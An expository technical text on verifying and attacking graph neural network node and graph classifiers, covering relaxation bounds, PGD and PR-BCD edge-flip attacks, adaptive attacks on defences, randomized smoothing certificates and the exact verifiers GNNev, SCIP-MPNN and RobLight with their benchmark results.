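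Suppose the margin is $0.4 + xz$, where $x$ is between 0 and 1, $z$ is between −1 and 0, and $z \ge x - 1$. The true minimum is 0.15, at $x = 1/2$ and $z = -1/2$. At that point the two inequalities allow the product to be −1/2, although it is actually −1/4, so the first bound is −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness. Splitting the range of $x$ at 1/2 raises the lowest permitted product to −1/3 in the lower half and −1/4 in the upper half. The new bound is 0.4 − 1/3 ≈ 0.067, which is positive, so one split is enough to prove robustness.

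On Cora-ML, about 80% of Zügner and Günnemann's runs stopped within 50 rounds. Their method certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation.

### Why a negative upper bound is not a witness

The algorithm also keeps an upper bound on the program's minimum and stops when either bound crosses zero. In the example, the exact product at $x = 1/2$, $z = -1/2$ gives an upper bound of 0.15. If the constant were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the upper bound would be −0.05. Zügner and Günnemann record such a case as "no decision", although a negative upper bound on the worst-case margin would normally prove that the prediction is not robust.

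This is because the bilinear program is itself a relaxation. Its weights may not correspond to any graph, and its hidden units may have outputs that the network never computes. A negative upper bound shows that the program's minimum is negative, so further splitting cannot produce a certificate, but it doesn't show whether any set of deletions flips the prediction. To look for a witness, one could delete the edges whose weights are near zero in the solution, recompute the degree-based weights and run the exact GCN.

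Exact verifiers use optimization programs in which every feasible solution corresponds to a real graph and the program computes the network's output exactly, so a solution with a negative objective proves non-robustness. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) therefore defines an attack as any feasible solution with a negative objective.

When the budget is one deletion, no relaxation is needed, because one can try every edge near the target. Zügner and Günnemann report that changing a single edge can alter the predictions of up to 11% of nodes. In their tests, training on attacked graphs did not seem to raise provable robustness to deletions. Only their 2019 training procedure, designed for word changes, raised it on all three citation graphs.

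### Greedy search and relaxed search

An attack search for one target looks for the edge changes, or flips, that lower the margin most within a global budget $B$.

Many attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss on the reference class instead of minimising the margin, which can make them choose a graph that leaves the prediction unchanged over one that changes it. Suppose one altered graph gives the reference class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while another gives the reference class 0.48 and the other two 0.49 and 0.03. The first graph has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.73, but only the second changes the prediction. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin in its attacks on single nodes for this reason.

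The simplest search is greedy. At each step it runs the network once for every possible single flip and keeps the flip that lowers the margin most. If the attacker can change only the target's own links in the 2,810-node version of Cora-ML, each step takes up to 2,809 runs. A faster version computes one gradient and flips the node pairs whose entries suggest the largest drop in the margin.

Greedy search can miss a witness even when it computes the effect of each edge flip exactly. The network from the subset-sum example adds up the attributes of the target's incoming neighbours to get $S$, and it scores class 1 at 1/2 and class 2 at $|S|$. Suppose the attributes are 4, 5, 8 and −8, so that $S = 9$ and class 2 wins by 8.5, and the attacker may delete two edges. Greedy search first deletes the edge from the neighbour with attribute 8, which cuts the margin to 0.5. Any second deletion would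 raise the margin, so the search stops without changing the prediction. Deleting the edges from the neighbours with attributes 4 and 5 instead gives $S = 0$ and a margin of −0.5, so class 1 wins.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) considers all flips together. It gives each possible flip a number between 0 and 1, runs the network on the resulting graph of fractional edges, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the margin. After each step it projects them back so that they stay between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $B$. At the end it uses the numbers as probabilities to draw several sets of whole flips, discards any set with more than $B$ flips, and keeps the one that lowers the margin most.

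In the example, small gradient steps from zero reach $S = 0$ when the deletion probabilities for the four edges are about 0.34, 0.43, 0.69 and 0. Their sum, 1.46, is within the budget, and the margin of the fractional graph is −0.5. Rounding each probability to the nearest whole number deletes only the edge from 8, which gives a margin of 0.5. A random draw that respects the budget deletes the edges from 4 and 5, but not the one from 8, about 5% of the time. Twenty such draws would have about a 65% chance of finding the witness.

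Only the drawn graph counts as proof, because the margin of the fractional graph can differ from the worst-case margin in either direction. It may be lower because no admissible graph has to attain it, or higher because gradient descent may stop before it reaches the minimum of the relaxed problem. The fractional graph also meets the budget only on average. For example, four flip probabilities of 0.5 add up to 2, which meets a budget of two flips, but nearly a third of draws would make three or four.

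### Attacks on large graphs

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, which takes around 20 GB of memory on PubMed. On a graph of 111 million papers, the full table of pairs alone would fill 49 million GB. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this with an attack called PR-BCD, which looks at only a small random block of pairs at a time:

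1. Draw a block of pairs at random and set all their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Run the network, take a gradient step for the pairs in the block, and project the probabilities back to the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive probability and replace those at zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is positive, drop the pairs with the lowest probabilities until half the block is new.
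4. After a fixed number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and only adjust the probabilities.
5. Draw whole flips within the budget and return the altered graph.

The attack's memory use, beyond what the network itself needs, grows with the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. Most pairs of nodes in a very large graph never enter the block, but the attack can still be effective without them. On the 111-million-node graph, it was tested against an undefended PPRGo, a scalable GNN that uses PageRank weights. It flipped the predictions for around 90% of the target nodes when the number of edges it could change was a quarter of the target's number of links.

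On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues changed a tenth of the edges to lower a GCN's accuracy over all test nodes at once. Accuracy fell from 83% to 66% with PGD, 65% with PR-BCD, and 62% with a simpler, greedy version of PR-BCD. Each result is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst altered graph, so one can run all the attacks and keep the lowest accuracy.

Attacks on many nodes with one shared budget also need a loss other than cross-entropy, which directs many changes at nodes that the network already misclassifies. On PubMed, a greedy gradient attack reduced accuracy twice as much when the loss counted only the correctly classified nodes.

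The choice of search can matter far more for single targets. On a citation graph of 169,000 papers, again with a budget of a quarter of each target's links, PR-BCD flipped a GCN's predictions for 92% of the targets. SGA, an older attack that chooses its edges on a simplified network without ReLUs, flipped 58%. Running only SGA would therefore have missed existing adversarial examples for about a third of the targets.

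### Attacks adapted to a defence

Weak search is most misleading when someone has modified the network to resist known attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by type and attacked seven, most of which were the most cited of their type. The usual test ran the defended network on altered graphs that had fooled an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead searched directly on each defended network, using full knowledge of its defence.

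The clearest case is SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. This keeps the graph's main patterns and filters out many of the edges that earlier attacks insert. Geisler and colleagues had tested it on Cora-ML with edge changes found on an ordinary GCN. With 10% of the edges changed, its accuracy was still at least 72%, compared with 78% on the clean graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues' adapted attack reduced accuracy to 9% by changing only 5% of the edges. The training sets differed, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

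Ordinary gradient attacks work poorly against SVD-GCN because the gradients through its low-rank approximation are unstable. The adapted attack keeps the approximation of the clean graph fixed and weights each candidate flip by an estimate of how much of it the approximation would preserve. This simplified model has usable gradients, but the attack uses it only to choose the flips. The final test runs the complete SVD-GCN, including the low-rank approximation, on the altered graph.

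Robustness was measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, and the adapted attacks reduced this area by 40% on average over all seven defences. For attacks on all test nodes together, the area counts only accuracy above that of a network that ignores the edges. Under the adapted attacks, almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to make them more robust, so careless settings do not explain the result.

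Their experiments on single nodes used 120 targets per data split, with between 1 and 25 neighbours each. The strongest attack was usually the greedy search that runs the exact network for every flip. The attacks broke virtually all targets within a budget of twice the target's number of links.

Finding a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, which removes edges between papers with dissimilar words, and three days for SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that others can try them on new networks. If one of these graphs flips a new network's prediction, it is a witness for that network too. Passing the whole collection is weak evidence of robustness, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed a collection that lacked the graphs made for it.

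### Robustness by majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers by certifying a different classifier. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, defines the smoothed classifier $g$ for a base network $f$ as

$$g(G) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big[f(\tau(G)) = c\big],$$

where $\tau$ makes random changes to the graph, such as adding and deleting edges. The prediction of $g$ is the class that $f$ chooses most often on these noisy copies.

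The certificate uses only the vote shares. Suppose there are two classes, the noise flips each pair of nodes with probability 0.2, and the attacker may change one pair. On noisy copies of the clean graph, $f$ votes for the reference class 85% of the time. The attacked pair is in its clean state in 80% of these copies, but in only 20% of the noisy copies of the altered graph. The noise is otherwise the same.

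The proof covers every classifier that gives the reference class 85% of the votes on the clean graph. The worst of them votes for that class in every copy where the pair is in its clean state and in a quarter of the other copies, which gives 80% + 5% = 85%. On the altered graph, the class's share falls to 20% + 20% = 40%, so there is no certificate. If the original share were 90%, the share under the worst classifier would be 20% + 40% = 60%, and the prediction of $g$ would be provably robust.

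When a certificate of this kind fails, it does not supply a graph to test. The 40% is the share for a hypothetical classifier that depends almost entirely on one pair of nodes. The real network may not depend on that pair, and its share would then stay at 85%. The relaxation for word changes, by contrast, always supplies a candidate.

An attack on the base network $f$ doesn't fill the gap, because $f$ may change its prediction on one altered graph and still predict the original class on most noisy copies of that graph. In Geisler and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, PR-BCD changed 96% of an ordinary GCN's target predictions with as many edge changes as each target had links. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 49% for a smoothed GCN on Cora when the attacker may add or delete 15 edges. These results are compatible because the first is for an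 ordinary GCN and the second is for a smoothed one.

### Testing a flip of the smoothed classifier

A witness against $g$ is an altered graph on which a rival class wins the vote. Computing the vote shares exactly is usually infeasible, so one has to estimate them from a sample. With two classes and 1,000 noisy copies, 560 votes for the rival give a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 59%, which is good evidence that the prediction has changed. With 520 votes, the interval is about 49% to 55%, so the result is undecided. Sampling more copies would narrow the interval, but it would not prove that the rival wins.

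If the search tests many altered graphs and keeps the one with the most votes for the rival class, some of those votes may be due to chance, so the final candidate needs a fresh sample. One could also fix the random changes in advance and define the classifier as the majority vote over those copies. A flip would then be exact and anyone could repeat it, but the smoothing certificate would not carry over directly, because it applies to the vote over all possible copies.

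Sampling-based robustness certificates have the same weakness and hold only with a chosen probability. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) estimates a lower limit on the winning class's share and an upper limit on the runner-up's. If the two limits overlap, the classifier abstains. Anyone who claims a witness against such a classifier must say whether making it abstain counts as a flip.

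### Intercepting messages

Scholten and colleagues obtain stronger certificates by using one fact about the network, namely that information travels along edges. Their attacker controls a few whole nodes and can rewrite all their attributes, but the edges stay fixed. The noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and hides all of a node's attributes with probability $p_a$. An attacked node can affect the target's prediction on a noisy copy only if its attributes are visible and some path to the target survives. For a node with a single path of $\ell$ edges, the probability of this is

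$$\Delta = (1-p_d)^{\ell}\,(1-p_a).$$

In the worst case, every copy that a message reaches moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore robust when $p_1 - \Delta > p_2 + \Delta$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, respectively.

With $p_d = 0.5$ and $p_a = 0.6$, a direct neighbour has $\Delta = 0.2$ and a node two hops away has $\Delta = 0.1$. Suppose the vote shares are 85% and 10%. Attacking one neighbour leaves at least 65% against at most 30%, so the prediction is robust. With two attacked neighbours, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, which leaves 49% against 46%, so the prediction is still robust. With three, the chance rises to 0.488 and the certificate fails. The calculation does not identify which attributes would change a vote, so when it fails, it does not supply a candidate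 witness either.

Some failures to certify do not depend on the network. If the noise hides attributes but leaves the edges unchanged, $\Delta$ for $\rho$ attacked nodes is $1 - p_a^{\rho}$. A certificate requires $\Delta$ to be below one half, so $p_a$ must exceed 71% for two nodes and 93% for ten. With less noise, even a network that always votes for the same class would get no certificate.

Certifying Cora-ML took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for an earlier smoothing method. The certificate does not cover edge insertions, since an attacker who can add edges can create new paths for his messages.

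### Certified and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on worst-case accuracy only if both are measured for the same classifier, graph and set of allowed perturbations. The 2019 experiments on word changes met this condition, so their share of undecided nodes, about a sixth on Citeseer, measures the gap between certificates and attacks.

The figures for edge changes do not combine in this way. The smoothed GCN's certified accuracy was 49%, and the strongest attack left an ordinary GCN with 62% accuracy, but the 13-point difference is not meaningful because the two results come from different settings. The certificate applies to a smoothed classifier on Cora and allows 15 changes, while the attack alters a tenth of Cora-ML's edges and targets an unsmoothed network. A proper comparison would require searching for attacks on the smoothed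 classifier with the same budget and sampling its votes for each candidate.

On large graphs, even the certified figure may be impractical to compute, because smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the graph. Geisler and colleagues suspect that smoothing would be too slow for the graphs they attacked. On one of these, which has 2.4 million products as nodes, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a network that ignores the edges achieves. Without a certificate, the worst-case accuracy at that budget could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

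## Exact verifiers that return a proof or a witness

An exact verifier either finds an admissible perturbation that flips a node's prediction or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time or memory and leaves the node undecided. Three such tools for GNNs appeared in 2024 and 2025. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* presents SCIP-MPNN, Liu and colleagues built GNNev, and Lu and colleagues built RobLight. SCIP-MPNN and GNNev turn the question into a mixed-integer program, a set of constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. RobLight runs its own search over graphs.

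All three verify networks of the GraphSAGE type, which combine a node's own vector with an aggregate of its neighbours' vectors:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u\in N(v)\} + b^{(k)}\Big).$$

Here $N(v)$ contains the nodes with an edge into $v$, and the aggregate is the entrywise sum, maximum or mean. SCIP-MPNN handles only sums. None of the tools encodes how a GCN's degree-based weights change with the edges, so they can't determine robustness for the nodes that the GCN methods left undecided under edge deletions.

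### Writing an attack as constraints

GNNev's program describes every admissible graph together with everything the network computes on it. A network with $K$ layers needs variables only for nodes within $K$ hops of the target. The constraints are as follows:

- Each attribute of each node is a real variable between a lower and an upper limit.
- Each fragile pair $(u,v)$ has a switch $p_{uv}$, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 if he doesn't. The switches add up to at most the global budget, and those for edges into $v$ add up to at most $v$'s local budget.
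- A variable $a_{uv}$ holds what $u$ contributes to $v$. For an existing fragile edge, it equals $h_u$ if $p_{uv}=0$ and zero if $p_{uv}=1$. For an absent one, it is the other way round. (The printed equations have $h_v$ in place of $h_u$.)
- The message $m_v$ is the sum or maximum of these contributions. For the mean, a further variable $n_v$ counts the neighbours after the changes, and the constraint is $n_v m_v = \sum_u a_{uv}$.
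- Linear equations and ReLUs link each layer to the next.
- At the target, the highest rival logit is at least as high as the logit of the predicted class.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the switches and attributes describe a graph on which a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class. If it proves that no such values exist, the prediction is robust.

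The program can be large. Liu and colleagues bound the number of real variables by $5N^2D$, where $N$ is the number of nodes within reach and $D$ is the total length of the vectors over all layers. Suppose a Cora paper has 30 papers in reach, and the network has 1,433 attributes, two hidden layers of 32 units and 7 classes. The bound is then about 6.8 million. The true number is far lower when most pairs of papers have no edge and are not fragile.

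The constraint for the maximum is correct only for non-negative values, because it covers all existing and fragile edges and a deleted edge contributes 0. If a node loses one neighbour and its remaining neighbours have the attributes −1 and −3, the true maximum is −1, but the constraint gives 0. This error can't occur after a ReLU or with attributes that are 0 or 1, but with negative attributes in the first layer, the program as printed describes a different network.

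GNNev's program doesn't limit how many attributes can change. Limiting the number of changed words would require a binary variable for each word and a constraint on the sum of these variables. Both are easy to add to a mixed-integer program.

### From the relaxation to an exact answer

The ReLU needs a switch too. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $R < 0$ and $S > 0$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z-R(1-s),\qquad h\le S\,s,\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

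With $s=1$, these constraints force $h=z$, and with $s=0$, they force $h=0$. This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constants that turn constraints on and off. SCIP-MPNN uses four inequalities of the same kind to encode the product of an edge's switch and a hidden value.

If $s$ can be a fraction, the values of $h$ and $z$ fill exactly the triangle that Zügner and Günnemann used for word changes. A solver typically starts from this relaxation. If the relaxed answer isn't conclusive, the solver uses branch-and-bound, splitting the problem in two by setting a switch to 0 in one half and 1 in the other.

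One of the earlier word-change examples had the margin $1.2-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, with both inputs at −1. The attacker could make one flip: $a$ raised $z_1$ by 2, $b$ raised $z_2$ by 2, and $c$ lowered both by 1. The relaxed bound was −0.133, which left a robust node undecided. Splitting on the two ReLU switches settles it:

| Switches | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
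| $s_1=0$ | 0.2 | None |
| $s_1=1$ | −0.133 | Split on $s_2$ |
| $s_1=1,\ s_2=0$ | 0.2 | None |
| $s_1=1,\ s_2=1$ | 1.2 | None |

With $s_1=0$, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2. With both switches at 1, neither input can be negative, so the attacker must divide the one flip between $a$ and $b$, which brings both inputs only to zero. Every case that needs no further branching has a positive bound, so the prediction is robust.

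Exact search also finds a witness in the example with flips $a$, $b$ and $e$, where the 2019 method missed one. Flip $e$ had the best relaxed score, but in the exact program only $a$ and $b$ satisfy the constraint that the rival wins or ties, so the solver must return one of them.

### Narrower ranges for hidden values

The closer $R$ and $S$ are to the values the unit can take, the smaller the triangle and the fewer splits the solver needs. Both mixed-integer tools therefore use the budget to narrow the ranges before solving.

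Suppose a node has three incoming neighbours with the values 5, 3 and 1. The attacker can delete edges but not add them.

| Aggregation | Range if he can delete any number | Range if he can delete one |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| Maximum | 0 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Mean | 0 to 5 | 2 to 4 |

To bound a sum, SCIP-MPNN starts from the clean neighbours and applies the few changes that lower or raise the total most. This is called static bounds tightening. It can also recompute the bounds during the search, which is called aggressive bounds tightening. For instance, once the search has fixed the edge from the neighbour with value 5 as kept, the sum can't fall below 6.

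GNNev adds rules for the maximum and the mean. The mean is harder to bound because the number of neighbours changes. For each permitted combination of deletions and insertions, GNNev picks the best neighbours to keep and add, then takes the most extreme mean over all combinations. Liu and colleagues prove that some choice of edges attains these limits, so they are the tightest possible for one aggregate without more information about the neighbours.

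Networks with several layers are still a problem because the ranges widen with each layer. On Cora, with sum aggregation and one deletion allowed, the average width of a unit's range before ReLU grew more than tenfold per layer, from 0.58 in the first to 7.5 in the second and 92 in the third. Using the budget to tighten the ranges reduced the third-layer width from 105 to 92. It helped more with mean aggregation, where it reduced that width from 66 to 42.

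*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* reports that bounds tightening let the open-source solver SCIP solve 266 more graph-classification cases. On robust cases, tightening also took SCIP from about 10 times slower than the commercial solver Gurobi to about 3 times slower.

### Adding one layer at a time

The number of nodes within reach often grows quickly with the number of hops, so most of the program describes the early layers. GNNev adds the constraints for these layers only if it needs them. It first computes ranges for all layers, then gives the solver only the last layer's constraints and lets the hidden values that enter this layer vary freely within their ranges. If the solver finds no attack under these looser constraints, none exists, and GNNev returns "robust". Otherwise it adds the constraints for the layer before and solves again, keeping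 the redundant constraints that the solver derived in earlier rounds to speed up the search.

Suppose the predicted class has a constant score $c$, and the rival class's score is the sum of the hidden values at the target's two neighbours, $u$ and $v$. The edges into the target are fixed. Each neighbour has one incoming edge that contributes −1, so its hidden value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1)=0$ with the edge and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1)=1$ without it. The attacker can delete one of these two edges.

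| Score $c$ | Last layer only | Both layers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | No solution | Not needed | Robust |
| 1.5 | Both hidden values at 1 | No solution | Robust |
| 0.8 | Both hidden values at 1 | One edge deleted | Non-robust |

At $c=1.5$, the first round has a solution in which the rival scores 2. This isn't a witness, because setting both hidden values to 1 would take two deletions. The second round adds the edges and the budget, which leaves no solution. Only a solution to the complete program describes a real attack, so the verifier always has to run every round for a non-robust node.

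Liu and colleagues measured the effect of incremental solving by comparing GNNev with a version that solves the complete program at once. On Citeseer with sum aggregation and two deletions, incremental solving reduced the average time from 13.4 to 10.1 seconds. On Cora with max aggregation, the average time hardly changed, and GNNev was slower on slightly more than half of the nodes.

### Searching over incomplete graphs

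RobLight works with incomplete graphs, in which each pair of nodes is an edge, a non-edge or unknown. At the start, every fragile pair is unknown. RobLight does not use a general-purpose solver.

For each incomplete graph, RobLight calls a partial oracle, a fast procedure that returns one of three answers. SAT (satisfiable) means that some way of filling in the unknown pairs within the budget gives an attack. UNSAT means that none does, and UNKNOWN means that the procedure couldn't tell. The oracle has two parts:

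1. Put every unknown pair back to its state in the clean graph and run the network. If the prediction has flipped, return SAT.
2. Compute a range for every unit, layer by layer, that covers all ways of filling in the unknown pairs. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every rival, return UNSAT. (The printed inequality is the wrong way round.)

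If neither part succeeds, the answer is UNKNOWN. RobLight then picks an unknown pair and flips it, which uses one unit of the budget. If that case has no attack, it tries leaving the pair as it was. Each step down the search tree settles one more pair. Once no unknown pairs are left, or the budget is used up, only one graph remains, and running the network on it gives a definite answer.

In the example with $u$ and $v$, take $c=1.5$. The clean graph isn't an attack, but the rival's score could reach 2 if both edges were missing, so the first call returns UNKNOWN. RobLight then deletes the edge into $u$, which uses up the budget and gives the rival a score of 1, so the second call returns UNSAT. Next it keeps that edge, which leaves only the edge into $v$ unknown and limits the rival's score to 1, so the third call also returns UNSAT. The prediction is therefore proved robust in three calls.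 With $c=0.8$, the graph evaluated in the second call is a witness.

Part of RobLight's speed comes from multiplying by the weight matrix before adding up the neighbours. Suppose a node may or may not have an edge to a neighbour with hidden vector (1, 1), and a unit in the next layer computes the first entry minus the second. The neighbour contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. If RobLight aggregated first, each entry would have its own range from 0 to 1, and the computed range for the difference would be −1 to 1. The reordering doesn't work when the aggregation function is the maximum, which Lu and colleagues found the hardest of the three aggregation functions for RobLight.

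RobLight also settles the edges nearest the target first, and after each change it recomputes only the values that the change can affect. On Cora with sum aggregation and a budget of 10, it averaged 0.002 seconds on the cases that every version could solve, compared with 5.1 seconds without any of the optimisations. Narrowing the ranges with the budget made no measurable difference here, although it matters a lot to the mixed-integer tools.

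In the worst case, the number of calls doubles with every fragile edge, so 30 edges could take about two billion calls. The search made far fewer calls in Lu and colleagues' experiments on Cora, where the average corresponds to about 500 for 30 edges.

### Results on citation graphs

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with sum aggregation and 32 units in each hidden layer. The attacker could only delete edges, and verification had a time limit of 300 seconds per node. SCIP-MPNN checks only one preselected rival class, so GNNev did the same in this test.

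| Graph and budget | SCIP-MPNN: nodes solved | Average time | GNNev: nodes solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1 | 2,708 of 2,708 | 13.8 s | 2,708 | 5.1 s |
| Cora, 10 | 2,706 | 13.9 s | 2,708 | 8.1 s |
| Citeseer, 1 | 3,308 of 3,312 | 9.6 s | 3,312 | 6.1 s |
| Citeseer, 10 | 3,307 | 10.3 s | 3,308 | 9.5 s |
| Citeseer, 50 | 3,305 | 10.4 s | 3,295 | 9.4 s |

With a budget of 10 deletions on Cora, GNNev proved 2,251 nodes robust and found witnesses for the other 457. Its advantage over SCIP-MPNN shrank as the budget grew, and at 50 deletions on Citeseer it solved ten fewer nodes than SCIP-MPNN.

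Lu and colleagues then added a fourth layer. They tested every node at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, again with a limit of 300 seconds. Besides Cora and Citeseer, they used three small graphs, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, in which an edge gives little information about the classes of the nodes it joins. The next table gives the results for sum aggregation with every rival class checked, counting each node at each budget as one case.

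| Graph | Cases | RobLight: robust / non-robust / unsolved | GNNev: robust / non-robust / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 6,824 / 4,002 / 6 | 4,741 / 3,381 / 2,710 |
| Citeseer | 13,248 | 10,216 / 3,012 / 20 | 9,439 / 2,928 / 881 |
| Cornell | 732 | 327 / 405 / 0 | 292 / 383 / 57 |
| Texas | 732 | 305 / 427 / 0 | 273 / 382 / 77 |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 645 / 356 / 3 | 547 / 306 / 151 |

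GNNev solved every Cora node at these budgets with three-layer networks, but only three quarters of the Cora cases with four-layer networks, and it took 23 seconds on average on the ones it solved. Some of that difference may come from the hardware, since Lu and colleagues gave each case 8 GB of memory and Liu and colleagues used a server with 252 GB. When the networks used the maximum instead of the sum, GNNev solved 7,092 of the Cora cases in 94 seconds on average, and RobLight solved 10,813 in 0.36 seconds.

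GNNev also failed on 419 Cora nodes with a budget of one deletion, although deleting each of Cora's 5,429 edges in turn would show whether any given node is robust. At such a small budget, the mixed-integer program is harder to solve than this direct search.

SCIP-MPNN solved more cases than GNNev in this second comparison. With one preselected rival and four layers, it solved 8,912 of the Cora cases, against 7,509 for GNNev and 10,812 for RobLight. Lu and colleagues ran SCIP-MPNN with SCIP instead of Gurobi because the Gurobi version has a known fault.

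These are still tiny networks. Lu and colleagues know of no tool that reports exact results for more than four layers with 32 units each.

### Whether proofs or witnesses take longer

The answer depends on the tool. Lu and colleagues measured average times at a budget of 10 deletions, with every rival checked, for cases whose verdict was the same whether the tool checked one rival or all of them:

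| Graph | RobLight, robust | RobLight, non-robust | GNNev, robust | GNNev, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.02 s | 0.06 s | 10.4 s | 25.0 s |
| Citeseer | 0.38 s | 0.01 s | 12.9 s | 26.6 s |

RobLight finds witnesses quickly because every call to its oracle runs the network on a real graph, and one of the first few graphs is often an attack. To prove robustness, it has to rule out every branch. GNNev can sometimes prove robustness from the last layer alone, but it returns a witness only after solving the complete program. Consistent with this, GNNev's average times on Cora with three layers and 10 deletions work out at about 6.5 seconds for a robust node and 16 for a non-robust one, based on figures from Liu and colleagues.

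Lu and colleagues conclude that robust cases are easier for mixed-integer solvers, but these averages leave out the cases that GNNev didn't solve, and most of those were robust. At one deletion on Cora, RobLight found 2,126 robust and 582 non-robust nodes, while GNNev found 1,714 and 575. If the two tools agree wherever both give a verdict, 412 of the 419 nodes GNNev failed to solve were robust. GNNev proves some nodes robust very quickly, but over all four budgets it failed on 31% of the robust Cora cases and 16% of the non-robust ones.

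Checking every rival class instead of one preselected class makes witnesses quicker to find but proofs of robustness slower. On Cora, RobLight's average time fell from 1.58 to 0.06 seconds for non-robust cases and rose from 0.38 to 1.02 seconds for robust ones.

### Fraud graphs, new edges and changed attributes

Liu and colleagues also verified three-layer fraud-detection networks on a graph of 11,944 Amazon users and another of 45,954 Yelp reviews. From each graph they tested 1,000 correctly classified nodes that had between 2 and 200 nodes within three hops. The Amazon graph averages 29 edges per node, so this limit probably excludes most of the well-connected users. The results therefore give little evidence of how well GNNev would work on them.

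For edge additions, Liu and colleagues made only one absent edge into each node fragile, chosen at random. On Cora, that is one of roughly 2,700 edges an attacker could add at each node. GNNev solved every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp, but on Citeseer with max aggregation it left 152 unsolved at a budget of 10. They call the verifier exact only with respect to the given fragile edges, so a "robust" verdict doesn't cover the edges left out. Enlarging the set of fragile edges slows GNNev considerably.

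Attribute attacks were easier to verify, and GNNev finished all of them within the time limit. On networks that average over neighbours, Liu and colleagues let one attribute at a time vary between its lowest and highest values in the data. For the most vulnerable attribute, this flipped 75.8% of the predictions. One of the Amazon attributes is the length of the username, which a fraudster can choose freely. Letting it vary from 1 to 10 flipped 29.1% of the predictions.

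### Classifying whole graphs

Some GNNs classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, by adding up the final vectors of all its nodes. Every node can then affect the prediction, so a verifier can't discard any part of the graph, and GNNev's early rounds save less work. The two usual test sets are MUTAG, with 188 molecules averaging 18 nodes, and ENZYMES, with 600 graphs averaging 33 nodes.

With three layers and one edge change, GNNev solved all 188 molecules in an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for SCIP-MPNN. Only six were robust. With 10 changes, GNNev solved 136 molecules and SCIP-MPNN solved 70, and neither proved any molecule robust. On ENZYMES with 5 changes, GNNev solved 152 of the 600 graphs and SCIP-MPNN solved 35.

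Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks with 16 units per hidden layer, let the attacker add edges as well as delete them, and raised the time limit to 600 seconds. On MUTAG, RobLight solved all 1,128 combinations of molecule and budget, averaging 0.14 seconds each, while SCIP-MPNN solved 478. On ENZYMES, RobLight checked every rival class. It proved 160 of the 3,600 cases robust, found witnesses for 3,396 and left 44 unsolved.

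### Trusting a verdict of "robust"

One can check a witness by rerunning the network on it, but this doesn't work for a verdict of "robust". To accept that verdict, one has to trust the software or use a proof log, a file that records the solver's reasoning so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

For the example with flips $a$, $b$ and $c$, the log would list the three final cases and the inequalities that give each one its positive bound. The inequalities for $s_1=0$ fix the first unit's output at 0 and limit the second's to at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2. The checker confirms that the three cases cover every setting of the switches and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't have to search, but the log can be very large if the solver needed many splits.

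Liu and colleagues write that mixed-integer methods permit certificates of this kind, which RobLight can't produce, and cite *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017). But they don't report producing or checking any for GNNev, so GNNev's published "robust" verdicts also depend on trusting its solver, Gurobi. RobLight's search tree could in principle serve as a log. A checker would recompute the ranges at the end of each branch and confirm that the branches cover every admissible graph.

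Rounding is a particular risk with big-M encodings. By default, Gurobi treats a switch as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one. On the Amazon graph with sum aggregation, a second-layer unit's range could be up to 14,692 wide. If the upper limit $S$ is that large, a ReLU switch at 0.00001 counts as off but still lets the unit output about 0.15. Running the network on the proposed attack exposes a false attack of this kind, but this check cannot detect a false proof of robustness.

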